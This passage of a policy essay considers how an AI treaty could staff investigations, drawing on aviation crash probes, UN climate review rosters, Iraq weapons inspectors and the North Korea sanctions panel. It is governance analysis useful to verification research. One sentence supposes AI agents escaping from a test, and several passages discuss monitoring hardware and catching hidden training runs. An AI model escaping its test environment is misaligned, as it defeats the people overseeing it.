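Air accident investigators have dealt with a similar staffing problem for decades. Boeing and Airbus build most of the world's large airliners, and when one crashes, the people who best understand its flight computers usually work for the company that may be at fault. Investigators let these people examine evidence, run tests and argue, but a government agency writes the findings, whereas the ozone committees give such experts a vote. The manufacturer also doesn't pick its own investigators, which OpenAI did after the Hugging Face attack.

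### Who leads and who may take part

Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty on civil aviation, sets the international rules for accident investigations. The state where the crash happened leads the investigation, but it can hand all or part of the work to another state or a regional organisation, according to Uniting Aviation's *What are the accident investigation provisions in Annex 13*. The states where the aircraft was registered, where the airline is based, where the aircraft was designed and where it was built also have a right to take part. For a Boeing, the United States is at least the state of design and the state of manufacture.

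Each of these states may send an accredited representative, normally an official from its own investigation agency. According to the UK AAIB's *The AAIB's role in aircraft accident and serious incident investigations overseas*, representatives can visit the scene, examine the wreckage, suggest lines of questioning for witnesses and receive copies of the documents, and they have "full access to all relevant evidence as soon as possible". In return, their states must promptly supply what they know about the aircraft and crew, according to *ICAO Annex 13 at a glance* by the pilots' federation IFALPA.

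Company engineers take part as advisers to these representatives. When the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency responsible for the annex, audits a state, it asks whether the state appoints advisers proposed by the airline or the aircraft's designers and builders. Companies therefore propose their own people, but American regulations, reproduced by FindLaw, place these advisers under the direction and supervision of the representative from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US investigation agency. A Boeing engineer at a crash site in Africa answers to an American official, who is taking part in an investigation led by another state.

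The lead state writes the report, but before finalizing it must send a draft to the participating states, which have 60 days to comment. If the lead state rejects their comments, they can ask for the comments to be appended to the final report (NTSB 2022). Only states have this right, so a manufacturer that disagrees with the draft has to persuade its government's agency to object.

### The American party system

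The NTSB uses a similar arrangement for domestic accidents, largely because it is small. According to the NTSB's *The Party System*, it has about 400 employees and investigates about 2,000 aviation accidents and incidents a year, plus 500 in other kinds of transport, or about six cases per employee. It therefore designates companies and other organisations as "parties", which lend it their specialists. The aviation regulator, the FAA, is a party by law. The NTSB chooses the others at its discretion and admits only those with useful expertise.

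Parties help establish the facts, and they sign a form describing participation as a privilege that confers no rights. NTSB staff then draft the report, and the agency's five board members, nominated by the president and confirmed by the Senate, vote on the probable cause (NTSB, 2024). Parties can propose findings to the board but cannot vote.

Under the form, the NTSB also excludes anyone who holds a legal position, pursues "litigation interests", or represents claimants or insurers, and an organisation that breaks this rule can lose its party status. The rule keeps out people whose job is to win a lawsuit, but it still admits engineers whose employers expect one, and those engineers may work with their company's legal department after they return.

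Victims' families cannot be parties either. Lawline's *Who Gets to Talk*, a course for litigators, describes them as perhaps the people with the greatest interest in knowing what went wrong. Most families have no relevant expertise, but they could hire engineers, who would have a motive to look for faults that the manufacturer would rather not find.

*Safety in the Skies*, a 1999 study that the NTSB requested from the research organisation RAND, criticised the party system, mainly because the companies helping to investigate a major crash often later become defendants in court. RAND thought this could make the system unreliable in complex cases. It recommended that the NTSB also draw on outside laboratories and universities, but did not recommend excluding the companies.

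Defenders of this arrangement can fairly reply that the NTSB, with 400 employees, could not keep its own specialist in every system of every aircraft. The parties also tend to check one another, because an airline would prefer to blame the design, a manufacturer would prefer to blame the pilots, and the pilots' union will look hard at both the design and the training. Interests are better balanced this way than they would be on a panel of the accused developer's competitors. But if every party has a reason to leave something out, an investigator still has to notice the omission, and RAND's proposal for outside experts addresses that problem.

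### Ethiopian Airlines flight 302

On 10 March 2019 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. Another MAX had crashed in Indonesia less than five months earlier, killing 189. In both cases a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air gave a false reading, and in response a new piece of Boeing software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals, so the Indonesian crew had never heard of it, although the Ethiopian crew had.

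Only Ethiopian investigators sat on the committee that investigated the 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash in Ethiopia, according to SKYbrary's *B38M, en-route south east of Addis Ababa Ethiopia, 2019*. Experts from Boeing, its suppliers and the NTSB assisted them. Ethiopia sent the flight recorders to the French agency, the BEA, in Paris to keep the analysis independent of Boeing, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023).

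The investigation still depended on the manufacturers for important facts. The flight data recorder had not captured two warning messages about speed and altitude that should have appeared on the pilots' screens. According to the BEA, the investigators calculated that the messages had appeared and confirmed this in Boeing's engineering simulator. The maker of the faulty sensor ran wind-tunnel tests and modelled how the sensor had broken, then concluded that only an impact, most likely with a bird, could explain the readings. The company therefore supplied much of the evidence against a finding of bad workmanship, from which it had a lot to lose.

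Ethiopia was not persuaded, and its final report, released in December 2022, named MCAS as the only probable cause and suggested that production defects had made the sensor fail. The NTSB and the BEA agreed that MCAS was a major cause but rejected the theory about the sensor. The NTSB said there was no evidence for it and noted that the Ethiopian team had not searched for bird remains where the sensor failed.

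Both agencies also thought the report was too lenient on the crew and the airline. According to the BEA, the crew made mistakes before MCAS activated. The captain kept trying to engage the autopilot when the procedure was to disengage it, and nobody reduced the engines from take-off thrust. The aircraft was soon flying so fast that the pilots could not turn the manual wheel that might have raised the nose. The BEA also faulted the airline for distributing information about MCAS only through a software system, which could not show whether pilots had understood it. It regretted that Ethiopia had cut parts of the cockpit transcript that showed the first officer struggling.

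Every agency in this dispute had some tie to the result. The Ethiopian government owns the airline, and the investigation bureau was part of the government's civil aviation authority. The NTSB represents Boeing's home country. Jeff Guzzetti, a former NTSB investigator, conceded to the Seattle Times that the agency is "somewhat compelled" to consider an American manufacturer's views, though he said it bases its conclusions on facts. The BEA's support is more persuasive, because France is home to Boeing's main rival and the BEA had examined the recorders itself. But France also had some interest in the result, since the French company Safran makes the MAX's engines jointly with the American company GE.

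### Publishing a disagreement

The NTSB commented on a first draft in 2021, found the revised draft inadequate and sent longer comments. Ethiopia neither adopted nor appended the longer comments, and its final report linked to the earlier, outdated set instead. The NTSB received the report on 27 December 2022 and published its comments on its own website the same day, which it called an unusual step. The BEA published its comments in early January. Later that month, the NTSB (2023) also objected to material it had not been able to review before publication.

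Ethiopia could keep the dissents out of its own report, but the two agencies could still publish them. Both had taken part from the beginning and had seen the evidence, so they could make a technical argument as well as a complaint. Anyone can now compare the accounts, which agree on MCAS but differ on the bird, the crew and the training.

Not everyone thought this was a gain. Javier de Luis, an aerospace professor at MIT whose sister died in the crash, feared that the public would remember the bird and the pilots and forget that Boeing had built an aircraft that one broken sensor could bring down. John Lauber, a former NTSB member, made nearly the opposite complaint, that a report looking only at Boeing had missed safety lessons. Both concerns seem reasonable. A published dissent helps careful readers, but a company's defenders can also quote it.

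Boeing's statements did little to settle the cause. In a 2021 legal settlement, it accepted sole liability and declared that neither the pilots nor the airline was at fault. The NTSB and the BEA later contradicted this. Boeing declined to comment on the investigators' reports.

Soon afterwards, the FAA appointed de Luis to a panel that Congress had ordered to review Boeing's safety practices. As the brother of a crash victim, he would have a conflict of interest under almost any definition. But he was also an expert in the subject, everyone knew about his connection to the crash, and the panel was not deciding a particular case.

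### How much influence manufacturers have

The worst evidence about Boeing concerns what it disclosed before the 737 Max crashes. A US House of Representatives committee blamed the crashes partly on the company's unwillingness to share key technical information and described a "culture of concealment", according to *Boeing 737 Max families and lawyers react to damning US House*. The article comes from Irwin Mitchell, a law firm that acts for victims' families, but the findings are the committee's. Even an adviser from such a company who is completely honest with investigators may not know what colleagues have concealed.

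The NTSB's conduct is some evidence that manufacturers do not control their home agencies. In September 2019, more than three years before Ethiopia's final report, the NTSB issued seven recommendations to the FAA about the assumptions used in safety assessments of aircraft designs (NTSB, 2019). The FAA had approved MCAS partly on the basis of those assumptions. The NTSB was still assisting both foreign investigations when it issued the recommendations.

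India's investigation of Air India flight 171 has revived the argument. The Boeing 787 crashed shortly after leaving Ahmedabad on 12 June 2025, killing 260 people, 19 of them on the ground. A month later, India's Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau reported that both engines' fuel switches had moved from "run" to "cutoff" seconds after take-off. Boeing is probably not to blame if a pilot moved them, but it may be if an electrical or mechanical fault was responsible.

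Manufacturers have done much of the testing that bears on this question. The fuel control switch went to its manufacturer, and in July 2026 the Indian government told parliament that investigators had found nothing wrong with the switch's locking mechanism, according to Prokerala's *No defect found in fuel control switch of Air India plane*. The rest of the thrust control module was still under examination in Seattle. GE had examined the AI-171 engines, which it built, and sent its analysis to the bureau, according to Free Press Journal's *Jet Engine Manufacturer GE Aerospace Submits AI-171 Engines' Analysis To AAIB*.

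An interviewee quoted in *AI 171 Crash* (Zore, 2026) says many people feel that the bureau is under pressure not to find against Boeing or GE, because lost sales would mean fewer American jobs. This is a suspicion, not an example of interference, but it understandably spreads when the tests take place at the companies and the public cannot see the results.

The captain's father and a campaign group have asked India's Supreme Court for an independent investigation under the court's supervision. The bureau replied that the law gives it sole authority to investigate and forbids it to show cockpit recordings to any outside committee. According to The Pioneer's *Draft final probe report in Ahmedabad plane crash to be ready* (2026), it also argued that the investigation is already international because the states of design and manufacture take part. The participation of Boeing's home state will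 do little to reassure anyone who suspects the bureau of sparing Boeing. The pilots' federation may submit material, but the bureau, which is part of the Civil Aviation Ministry, decides whether to act on it.

The bureau missed the usual target of publishing within twelve months. On 18 November 2026 the government's lawyer told the court that the investigation was nearly finished and asked for two to three more weeks to follow international protocols (Mohanty, 2026, *Ahmedabad Air India crash probe in final stages*). India had not published the final report by early December, so it is too early to know whether the United States will dissent.

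### Using the model for a disputed training run

An AI treaty could separate advising from deciding in the same way. The accused developer's engineers would attend as advisers to their own government's representative. They would explain the logs, answer questions and see the draft finding, but none of them would sit on the panel that wrote it. The panel could then use their knowledge without treating them as independent. If their government disagreed with the finding, the panel would have to publish the government's reasons alongside it.

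An AI treaty could not copy aviation's rule that the state where the event happened leads the investigation, because that would put the accused government in charge of a dispute about its own data centre. Ethiopia had a milder conflict of interest when it investigated a crash by its own airline. The treaty would also need a standing international body with trained investigators, whereas in aviation each state is supposed to have its own agency.

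An AI treaty panel would also have to restrict representatives' access to evidence. Airbus engineers do not normally take part in the investigation of a Boeing accident, so Boeing can share its designs with investigators without revealing them to its main competitor. In a dispute over a training run, the accuser's most useful advisers would come from the accused company's rivals. The accuser's representative would therefore probably have to rely on the panel's description of some evidence, and could not write a dissent as well informed as the BEA's.

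Air investigators also start with evidence that the manufacturer does not control. The wreckage is at the crash site, and flight recorders are built to survive the crash, so Ethiopia could send the recorders to Paris without asking Boeing. An AI developer holds its own logs and could alter them before investigators arrive. The closest equivalent to a flight recorder would be a sealed device that records what the chips do and that a laboratory in a third country could read. States would have to install it before a dispute began.

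The largest difference is in the company's incentives. Boeing had strong reasons to hide its mistakes, but it also needed to know why its aircraft were crashing, because regulators grounded the MAX after the second accident and a third would have been a disaster for the company. An AI developer whose agents had escaped from a test would be in a similar position. But a developer accused of secretly training a model already knows whether it did, and if it is guilty, it gains nothing by helping the panel find out. The aviation model therefore suits AI accidents better than it suits cheating. In a cheating case, the panel would have to treat explanations from the developer's engineers as one side's evidence.

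## Reviewers of national climate reports

A treaty limiting AI would need an international supply of trained investigators, and countries in the UN climate treaties have tried to create a similar supply of reviewers for emissions reports. Under the 1992 UN Framework Convention on Climate Change (UNFCCC) and the agreements that followed it, governments report their own greenhouse gas emissions, and teams of foreign experts check the reports. The experts come from a roster that governments fill, and most have other jobs to return to.

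Since 2024, the reviewers' main task has been to check the reports that countries must submit every two years under the 2015 Paris Agreement. Each report includes an inventory of the country's estimated emissions and an account of its progress towards the climate target it set itself.

### From nomination to signature

Experts apply to join the roster by filling in an online profile, which an official in their own government approves or rejects (UNFCCC, *Roster of Experts*). Intergovernmental organisations can also nominate people. *Challenges and Proposed Reforms to the UNFCCC Expert Review Process* (Hanle, Gillenwater and colleagues, 2019) criticises government approval for adding political friction and needlessly shrinking the pool in some countries. The friction would probably be worse for AI, because a government has more reason to hold back an engineer who might explain its companies'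 methods to foreign colleagues than an emissions accountant.

According to the UNFCCC's *Training programmes for expert reviewers*, anyone can take the online courses, but only people on the roster can register for the examinations. Candidates need to pass a general course and then a specialist one, for example on inventories or progress towards targets. The UNFCCC lets experienced reviewers skip some of the specialist material.

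The secretariat, the treaty's permanent staff in Bonn, has made the exams easier to take in the new programme, which has more exam dates, no limit on places and only multiple-choice questions. *Potential reasons and measures to address the low rate* (Raut, 2024) reports that 43 people enrolled for the older inventory course in 2023, 24 withdrew or did not turn up, and 13 of the remaining 19 became eligible to review. Candidates averaged 83% on the multiple-choice questions about land use and forestry but only 36% on the open-ended ones. In agriculture, the averages were 58% and 26%.

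This should increase the number of qualified reviewers, but passing is now weaker evidence of a reviewer's ability. Reviewers have to notice what is wrong with a report without a list of possible answers, and the open-ended questions came closer to testing that. UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 3rd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2026) asks for hands-on practice to bridge the gap between the training and the reviews.

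The secretariat picks a team for each review from the people who have qualified. According to the rules on Gender Climate Tracker, it must balance regions and genders as far as possible, and the same team cannot review a country twice in a row. Each team has two lead reviewers, one from a developed country and one from a developing country, so both of the main blocs in climate politics have someone who took part in the whole review.

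The guidelines for reviewing developed countries' reports exclude nationals of the country under review and anyone it has nominated or funded, according to UNFCCC (2020). A US–China treaty could not simply copy this rule and the pairing of lead reviewers. An American lead and a Chinese lead would both come from parties to the dispute, and excluding only the accused state's experts would leave the accuser's eligible. The treaty would probably have to exclude both countries' experts and pair, say, a lead from an American ally with one from a country more aligned with China.

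Before starting work, each reviewer signs an agreement to serve in a personal capacity, declare potential conflicts of interest and keep what they learn confidential. The agreement appears in UNFCCC's *Information sensitivity, classification and handling procedures* (2025). The main example of a conflict is having helped to prepare the report under review. The secretariat moves anyone who declares a conflict to another team. If the conflict is discovered after the review has begun and the secretariat cannot reassign the reviewer, the reviewer may continue but must stay out of discussions of confidential information. Anyone who breaks the agreement must leave the review and may not take part in future ones.

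The rule on late conflicts is too lenient for a panel that has to judge an accusation, because the conflicted reviewer can still help write the findings. Under the agreement, reviewers also have no legal immunity for their work unless the country under review grants it. An engineer about to find that an American or Chinese company had cheated would want stronger protection.

An AI treaty could borrow some of the climate rules on confidential information. During a visit, a country can keep possession of confidential documents and let the reviewers read them under supervision. A developer that would never send a copy of its code abroad might let a panel read it this way. But under the climate rules a country can also refuse to show confidential information at all, and an accused government would be tempted to do so.

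### Greece loses its trading rights

Under the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement that preceded Paris, a technical finding could have legal consequences. The protocol set binding emission limits for developed countries and let them trade allowances. In April 2007 a review team visited Athens while Greece was transferring responsibility for its emissions inventory from one institution to another. The team doubted that the new arrangements could keep producing a reliable one. It listed the problem as a "question of implementation", a formal label that sent the matter to the protocol's compliance committee.

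On 17 April 2008 the committee's enforcement branch declared Greece in breach of the rules on national inventory systems. It told Greece to submit a plan for correcting the breach and suspended it from emissions trading. Another review team visited later that year, and the branch restored Greece's right to trade in November.

The reviewers described a technical failing, and a separate body decided the consequences. An AI treaty could divide the work this way, and a panel member might find it easier to report a discrepancy in a company's logs than to vote for sanctions against a nuclear power. But the reviewers had faulted Greece's record-keeping and had not accused it of hiding emissions, so Greece could recover its rights within seven months by improving its records. A government whose company had secretly trained a forbidden model would have much more to lose by cooperating.

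Another team went to Athens in March 2026, this time under the Paris Agreement, according to the list of reviews from UNFCCC (2026). Paris reviewers can recommend that a country correct its next report, but they cannot start a case that ends in a suspension. The Paris Agreement's compliance committee has 12 members, according to Gender Climate Tracker's *Modalities and procedures for the effective operation of the committee*. The agreement requires the committee to be "non-punitive", and the committee needs a country's consent before considering faults in that country's reports. The faults must also be "significant and persistent", and in May 2026 the lead reviewers were still helping the committee work out what that meant.

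Paris reviewers also have to take a lot on trust. Countries must report the climate policies that matter most. According to UNFCCC's *Conclusions from the 2nd meeting of lead reviewers of biennial transparency reports* (2025), reviewers should accept a country's statement that it has done so unless clear evidence contradicts it. This is reasonable when the aim is to help governments write better reports, but it would work poorly for finding a hidden training run.

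The mild terms probably help explain why so many governments take part. China's first report was reviewed in Bonn in September 2025. But mild terms do not guarantee participation. The United States had not submitted its 2025 emissions inventory by October of that year, according to UNFCCC's *Technical review of greenhouse gas inventories of Parties included in Annex I* (2025). It also does not appear among the 82 Paris reviews held by 19 May 2026.

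### 1,939 names

In February 2019 the roster listed 1,939 experts from 168 countries. But over the previous three years, 73 countries supplied no reviewers and another 14 supplied one each, according to Hanle and colleagues. Brazil supplied the most, with 38, followed by China with 31 and Japan with 30.

In October 2017, only 519 of the 1,147 inventory experts on the roster (45%) had passed all the exams required to review developed countries. About 28% of the experts whom the secretariat invited to inventory reviews between 2016 and 2018 declined. If all 519 qualified experts had been invited and had declined at the same rate, about 374 would have accepted, or roughly one in three of the inventory experts on the roster.

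To allow for refusals, Hanle and colleagues add 28% to the number of reviewers needed in their forecast, which is too little. If 28% of people decline, the secretariat has to invite about 39% more people than it needs. Planners of an AI roster could easily make the same mistake, and it would be more serious because the refusal rate would probably be higher.

Experts who declined to review did so mainly because they were busy or had no funding. The secretariat pays travel costs for experts from developing countries, but experts from developed countries must find their own funding, usually from their governments. Those who leave government service often stop reviewing, however good they are. Nobody pays either group for their time. Some experts stop responding after the review week, leaving colleagues to finish their share of the report. The most committed reviewers were tired, and only 503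 people took part in inventory reviews between 2000 and 2018.

Hanle and colleagues estimated that funding and paying reviewers would cost about $4 million a year. They also recommended much more training. The shortage of reviewers is real, but the institute that published the paper has an interest in that recommendation because it trains reviewers, and over 30% of the experts on the roster are its alumni. In AI, $4 million would cover the annual earnings of only about two researchers in the top 1% of the industry, at 2019 rates.

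The first Paris reports were due at the end of 2024. By April 2024, 1,082 people had passed the general course, according to UNFCCC's *Training programme of experts for review under the Paris Agreement* (2024). But only 25 had passed everything needed to review energy emissions, the largest category in most countries, and 30 could review industrial emissions. More than 200 could review climate policies. The specialist inventory exams had only just begun, so the figures for energy and industry should have risen since. Still, a treaty body with a thousand trained experts could have too few qualified to review any one kind of case.

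By June 2025 the programme had certified 1,700 people, according to IPS News. EnviroNews Nigeria's *Country reviews strengthen global climate transparency* (2026) reports that only a little over 300 experts, less than a fifth of the number certified, took part in the 50 reviews held in 2024 and 2025. A shortage of money limited the number of reviews the secretariat could hold, so the low share does not show that the rest refused.

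Reviews have fallen behind the reports. Countries had submitted 129 reports by February 2026 (Jigme 2026, in *Transparency Outlook*), so at least 47 had still not been reviewed by mid-May. The second round of reports is due at the end of 2026.

Experts from developed countries have become harder to recruit. The roster was fairly balanced in 2017, listing 618 inventory experts from developing countries and 529 from developed ones. But as reviews under the Paris Agreement got under way, more and more of the experts nominated by developed countries declined because of limited funding and other work, according to UNFCCC's *BTR review newsletter* (2025). By the end of September 2025 the secretariat had put together 44 teams with a total of 335 places, and it said the refusals had made it harder to meet the rules on team membership.

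Pairing lead reviewers makes such a shortage worse, because each team needs a lead from each bloc and extra candidates from one bloc can't fill a gap in the other. If an AI treaty paired experts from two camps, either camp could slow down every case by not releasing its engineers, without having to object to anyone. The treaty could reduce this risk by paying the experts itself and letting the panel proceed with a substitute after a fixed time.

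Language further limits the choice of reviewers. At least one member of each Paris Agreement review team should be fluent in the language of the country under review. Under the older reviews, some experts had to check the same country year after year because few others could read its reports. An AI panel would need people who could question engineers in Chinese but were not Chinese nationals, and few of them would have the right technical knowledge.

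### Uneven reviews

Review teams do not always treat similar problems in the same way. In their May 2026 conclusions, the lead reviewers noted inconsistencies in how the first Paris teams identified and ranked countries' needs for help with their reporting. *Information on and analysis of issues raised by the TERTs* (Bubniene and Payo, 2025) reports that by June 2025 the secretariat had answered 270 requests for guidance on reviews of 32 countries, or about eight per country. These requests show how much the rules leave open even after training, but they are not a sign of bias, and careful reviewers may well ask more questions than careless ones.

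Inconsistency also does not show that reviewers favour their own bloc. To test that, researchers would have to compare how reviewers of different nationalities assessed similar reports. Researchers have compared judges' votes this way in other fields, but the lead reviewers' conclusions contain no such comparison.

In the older inventory reviews, reviewers often disagreed about the rules on forests and land use, so they could put a question to a committee of specialists without naming the country. The committee's members gave their individual views, and the review team decided for itself. An AI panel could use the same safeguard when asking developers' engineers whether a certain workload could plausibly need a certain number of chips. But there are so few frontier developers that the engineers would often guess which one the question was about.

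Software can apply the same test to every country. In 2025 the secretariat checked 41 developed countries' inventories with a partly automated spreadsheet. It flagged, for instance, any figure that jumped unusually far from one year to the next, and any emission rate far outside the range for other developed countries. The checks produced 7,712 findings, or about 188 per country. Most countries that answered a survey were satisfied, although three complained of extra work over changes they had already explained. Whoever sets the thresholds could still choose them to favour an ally, so rival governments would want to agree on them before any dispute.

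### What an exam could teach AI inspectors

Emissions accounting is teachable because it follows published methods. In the simplest estimates, a country multiplies a measure of activity, such as tonnes of coal burned, by a standard emission factor from the IPCC's guidelines. Reviewers check whether the country chose a suitable method and applied it correctly. They can also compare two estimates of carbon dioxide from fuel, one based on the country's total fuel supply and the other on the fuel each sector burned. The secretariat's tool flags differences of more than 5%.

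Chip accounting also compares two totals, so a treaty body could probably train ordinary auditors fairly quickly to do it, copy logs, protect secrets and write up findings. That would ease the shortage of experts for every part of an investigation that does not require frontier experience.

Climate reviewers can spot an odd emission rate because dozens of countries publish theirs. If one country's steelworks seem to emit half as much per tonne as everyone else's, even a newly trained reviewer knows to ask why. AI developers don't publish comparable figures for how many chip-hours they need to serve their customers, and estimating the best achievable figure is still an unsolved problem, so reviewers would have no agreed figure to check a developer's report against.

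The parties would therefore need to write the methods before the exam. A standing committee that included developers' engineers could draft them, but it would have to keep revising them. Climate reviewers still work mainly from guidelines published in 2006, but an AI inspector whose idea of a normal computing cluster dated from 2024 would already be badly out of date.

Training would also have to prepare inspectors for deception, which the climate courses have little reason to cover. Hanle and colleagues recommend simulated reviews, and trainers for an AI treaty could go further by hiding a training run in realistic logs and seeing which candidates find it. A few former developer engineers could write exercises for hundreds of inspectors, which would be a better use of their time than sitting on every panel. The inspectors would learn the tricks those engineers had thought of but might still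 miss a new one.

A shared exam would also have some political value. If a Brazilian candidate passed an exam that Chinese and American experts had helped write, neither government could easily call that person incompetent. Either could still call the candidate biased, and a good exam result would not disprove that.

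## Inspectors and sanctions experts drawn from rival powers

An exam can show that an inspector is competent, but it won't reassure a government that suspects the inspector of spying or taking orders from a rival. International bodies have dealt with that suspicion in several ways. The UN borrowed weapons inspectors for Iraq from national governments, then hired its own when that arrangement failed. It put experts from rival powers on the same North Korea sanctions panel, but kept the largest powers off a chemical weapons mission to Syria. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, lets each state refuse inspectors by name.

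### Borrowed inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the Security Council created the UN Special Commission (UNSCOM) to rid Iraq of chemical and biological weapons and longer-range missiles. Most of its staff were on secondment, an arrangement in which a government or firm lends out an employee and usually keeps paying the salary. Secondment was attractive because governments already employed the specialists and covered the cost.

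UNSCOM's inspectors came from more than 40 countries, according to a press report in the archive of Global Policy Forum, a group that monitored the UN. But its funding was much less varied, because for its first years it had no UN budget and relied on contributions, especially from the US government.

UNSCOM also needed intelligence that only a few governments could supply. Iraq was hiding its weapons programmes far more elaborately than the inspectors had expected, so they turned to several intelligence services, notably those of the United States, Britain and Israel. The Independent reported that these services supplied experts in espionage. UNSCOM wanted this help for its own inspections, and an inspectorate might reasonably accept it when dealing with a state determined to cheat.

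The more damaging allegation was that the United States had used UNSCOM to spy for its own purposes. The Washington Post and The Boston Globe reported this in January 1999 and said the UN Secretary-General, Kofi Annan, had "convincing evidence". Annan's spokesman replied that Annan had "no evidence of any kind", according to another article archived by Global Policy Forum. He added that Annan did not supervise UNSCOM's operations and knew little about them day to day. In March, the Post reported in a longer article that American intelligence services had for three years placed agents and listening equipment in UNSCOM's teams to eavesdrop on Iraq's military, without telling UNSCOM.

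The newspapers relied largely on unnamed officials, so some details remain uncertain, but the reports did political damage regardless. The Arms Control Association, an American research group, thought they might have "fatally undermined" UNSCOM's credibility. Inter Press Service wrote that they had badly hurt Washington's position at the UN and vindicated Iraq's complaints of bias. The reports were not what ended the inspections, since Iraq had obstructed UNSCOM for years and the inspectors had already left in December 1998.

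### The UN hires its own

In early 1999, a UN panel reviewed the inspections and recommended using UN employees instead of experts on loan wherever possible, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*. That December, the Security Council replaced UNSCOM with the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix.

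Blix's plan for the new body, UNMOVIC, appears in a note by the United Nations (2000). Most staff would be UN employees, whom the UN Charter forbids to take instructions from any government. A government could still lend an expert free of charge, but only in special circumstances and with Blix's express approval. UNMOVIC would recruit from as many countries as it could. It would also keep a roster of specialists for particular inspections. They would have to complete UNMOVIC's own training before they joined and would work on UN contracts. The training covered weapons technology, civilian industry, safety, national sensitivities and how to handle hostile encounters.

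Governments could still supply intelligence, but UNMOVIC would not give them any in return. Only Blix and a single office would receive it. The office would assess it and share sensitive items only with Blix and the people he named. The plan also allowed the office to ask governments for clarification and to indicate what would interest UNMOVIC. This exception is sensible, but it meant that information could never flow entirely one way, because a government asked about a particular factory learns where the inspectors are looking.

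These changes left UNMOVIC with less experience. About two-thirds of UNSCOM's professional staff had left by April 2000. Those who remained on government contracts had to compete with outside candidates for UN posts. The plan acknowledged that knowledge had been lost and expressed the hope that a mix of old and new staff would limit the damage. UNMOVIC then had more than two years to train people, because Iraq did not let it in until November 2002. A panel asked to determine what a computing cluster did months earlier would not have that time to train.

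It is unclear how much the new rules increased acceptance of the inspectors. France, Russia and China abstained when the Security Council voted to create UNMOVIC, according to the Washington Institute. Iraq admitted the inspectors only when the United States was threatening to invade. Expertise also remained concentrated under UN contracts. Blix said that UNMOVIC had 30 American inspectors, more than from any other country, according to the Institute for Public Accuracy, which also quotes a critic's fear that the United States would hijack the new body as it had the old one. Replacing a government salary with a UN salary does not change an inspector's nationality, and the inspector may want a government job later.

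In the longer term, any inspectorate benefits greatly from a standing group of trained people who have worked together, which a body that borrows its staff for each job does not have. UNMOVIC still had a roster of more than 300 experts ready to serve after it withdrew from Iraq in March 2003, according to SourceWatch's *United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission*.

Pay, which mattered less in Iraq, would probably tempt the founders of an AI inspectorate to use seconded staff. No international organisation will match what developers pay their best researchers, but a developer or a government could lend an engineer for six months and keep paying the usual salary. The engineer would return to an employer with a strong interest in what the engineer had seen, and confidentiality rules would be hard to enforce against someone who never writes anything down. The treaty body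 could instead pay unusually high salaries to a few permanent specialists, which would do less harm than losing a party's trust.

A treaty body that employed its own staff would still face the other problem in the Post's story, the listening equipment. A device that taps the traffic between chips sits very close to the model, and a hidden transmitter in it could send out code or parts of the model. The accused state would want to take the device apart before installing it, and the accuser would want to be sure that nobody tampered with it afterwards. Both governments would need engineers they trusted for this, so choosing who examines the equipment is also a staffing decision.

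### Rival powers on the North Korea panel

In 2009 the Security Council set up a Panel of Experts to investigate breaches of its sanctions on North Korea. The panel came to have eight experts, including one from each of the Council's permanent members: the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France. They were supposed to serve independently of their governments, but according to the International Crisis Group, people have long suspected that some did not.

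The first public sign of trouble came in 2011, when the panel reported that North Korea and Iran appeared to be exchanging missile technology through a "neighboring third country", which diplomats said was China. The Chinese expert delayed the report for days by refusing to sign it, reportedly under pressure from Beijing, according to an article reproduced by China Digital Times. The report still reached the Security Council, though with somewhat less authority, and China did not gain control over the text.

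Russia had more success in 2018. It blocked the panel's interim report in August, and its ambassador, Vassily Nebenzia, said openly that Russia disagreed with "certain elements". The panel submitted an altered version in September, according to NK News, a specialist news service. The American ambassador, Nikki Haley, complained that the original had included alleged violations "implicating Russian actors" and that the panel had caved in (Lederer, 2018, *US accuses Russia of altering North Korea sanctions report*). Haley was hardly neutral, but Russia's own statements confirm that it held up the report because of its content.

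By 2021 the disagreement had moved into the reports, where the Chinese expert added a series of dissenting footnotes. The Crisis Group calls these highly unusual. Such footnotes seem much better than a refusal to sign, because readers can compare the objection with the main text and judge whether it has any substance, as they can with the French and American comments on the Ethiopian crash report.

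Eric Penton-Voak, a former British diplomat, coordinated the panel from May 2021 to April 2023. In Daum's *China, Russia obstruct North Korea sanctions reporting*, Penton-Voak says that the Chinese and Russian members were "obviously influenced by the views of their own capital cities" and worked to keep out anything those capitals would not accept. He expected the panel's next report to be "fundamentally diluted". He had a grievance, as NK News' *Ex-UN expert says China, Russia sabotaging North Korea sanctions investigations* reports that he was forced out after a dispute about his role, and he had spent 30 years working for one of the governments involved. Still, his account agrees with the Crisis Group's, which describes the Chinese and Russian experts as routinely questioning their colleagues' evidence and analysis.

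Panel members are supposed to question evidence, so it is hard to prove in any single case that one of them is doing so on a government's orders. A Chinese engineer who asks for another week to check the power readings from a Chinese data centre may be careful or may be stalling, and colleagues would see the same behaviour either way.

The panel's members did reach a consensus on the humanitarian consequences of the sanctions, but other disagreements kept any analysis of them out of an advance copy of one report, according to NK News' *UN report betrays infighting over humanitarian impact of North Korea sanctions*. One of the panel's reports also leaked in 2023 before reaching the Security Council, and Chinese officials argued that this cast doubt on members' respect for confidentiality. A leak from an AI panel could be more damaging because it might contain a developer's code.

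Despite all this, the Council's members broadly agreed until 2024 that the panel's work was a useful baseline for discussing North Korea, the Crisis Group writes. This gave governments that otherwise disagreed a shared set of facts. A finding that a Chinese expert has signed is also awkward for China to dismiss, which is presumably why Beijing cared about the signature.

### The veto and the replacement

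The Security Council had to renew the panel's mandate regularly, and any permanent member could veto the renewal. In March 2024 Russia vetoed a resolution that would have extended the panel's work to 30 April 2025, according to JURIST's *Russia vetoes renewal of UN expert panel monitoring North Korea* (2024). The panel therefore closed on 30 April 2024, although the sanctions stayed in force.

Nebenzia said that the panel had been "playing into the hands of Western approaches" and spreading biased information, according to the Arms Control Association's *Russia Ends North Korean Sanctions Panel*. Aaron Arnold, a former panel member, told the Taipei Times (2024) that the vote was linked to Russia's purchases of conventional arms from North Korea, which broke the sanctions. If he was right, Russia closed down a panel that would have gone on to investigate it.

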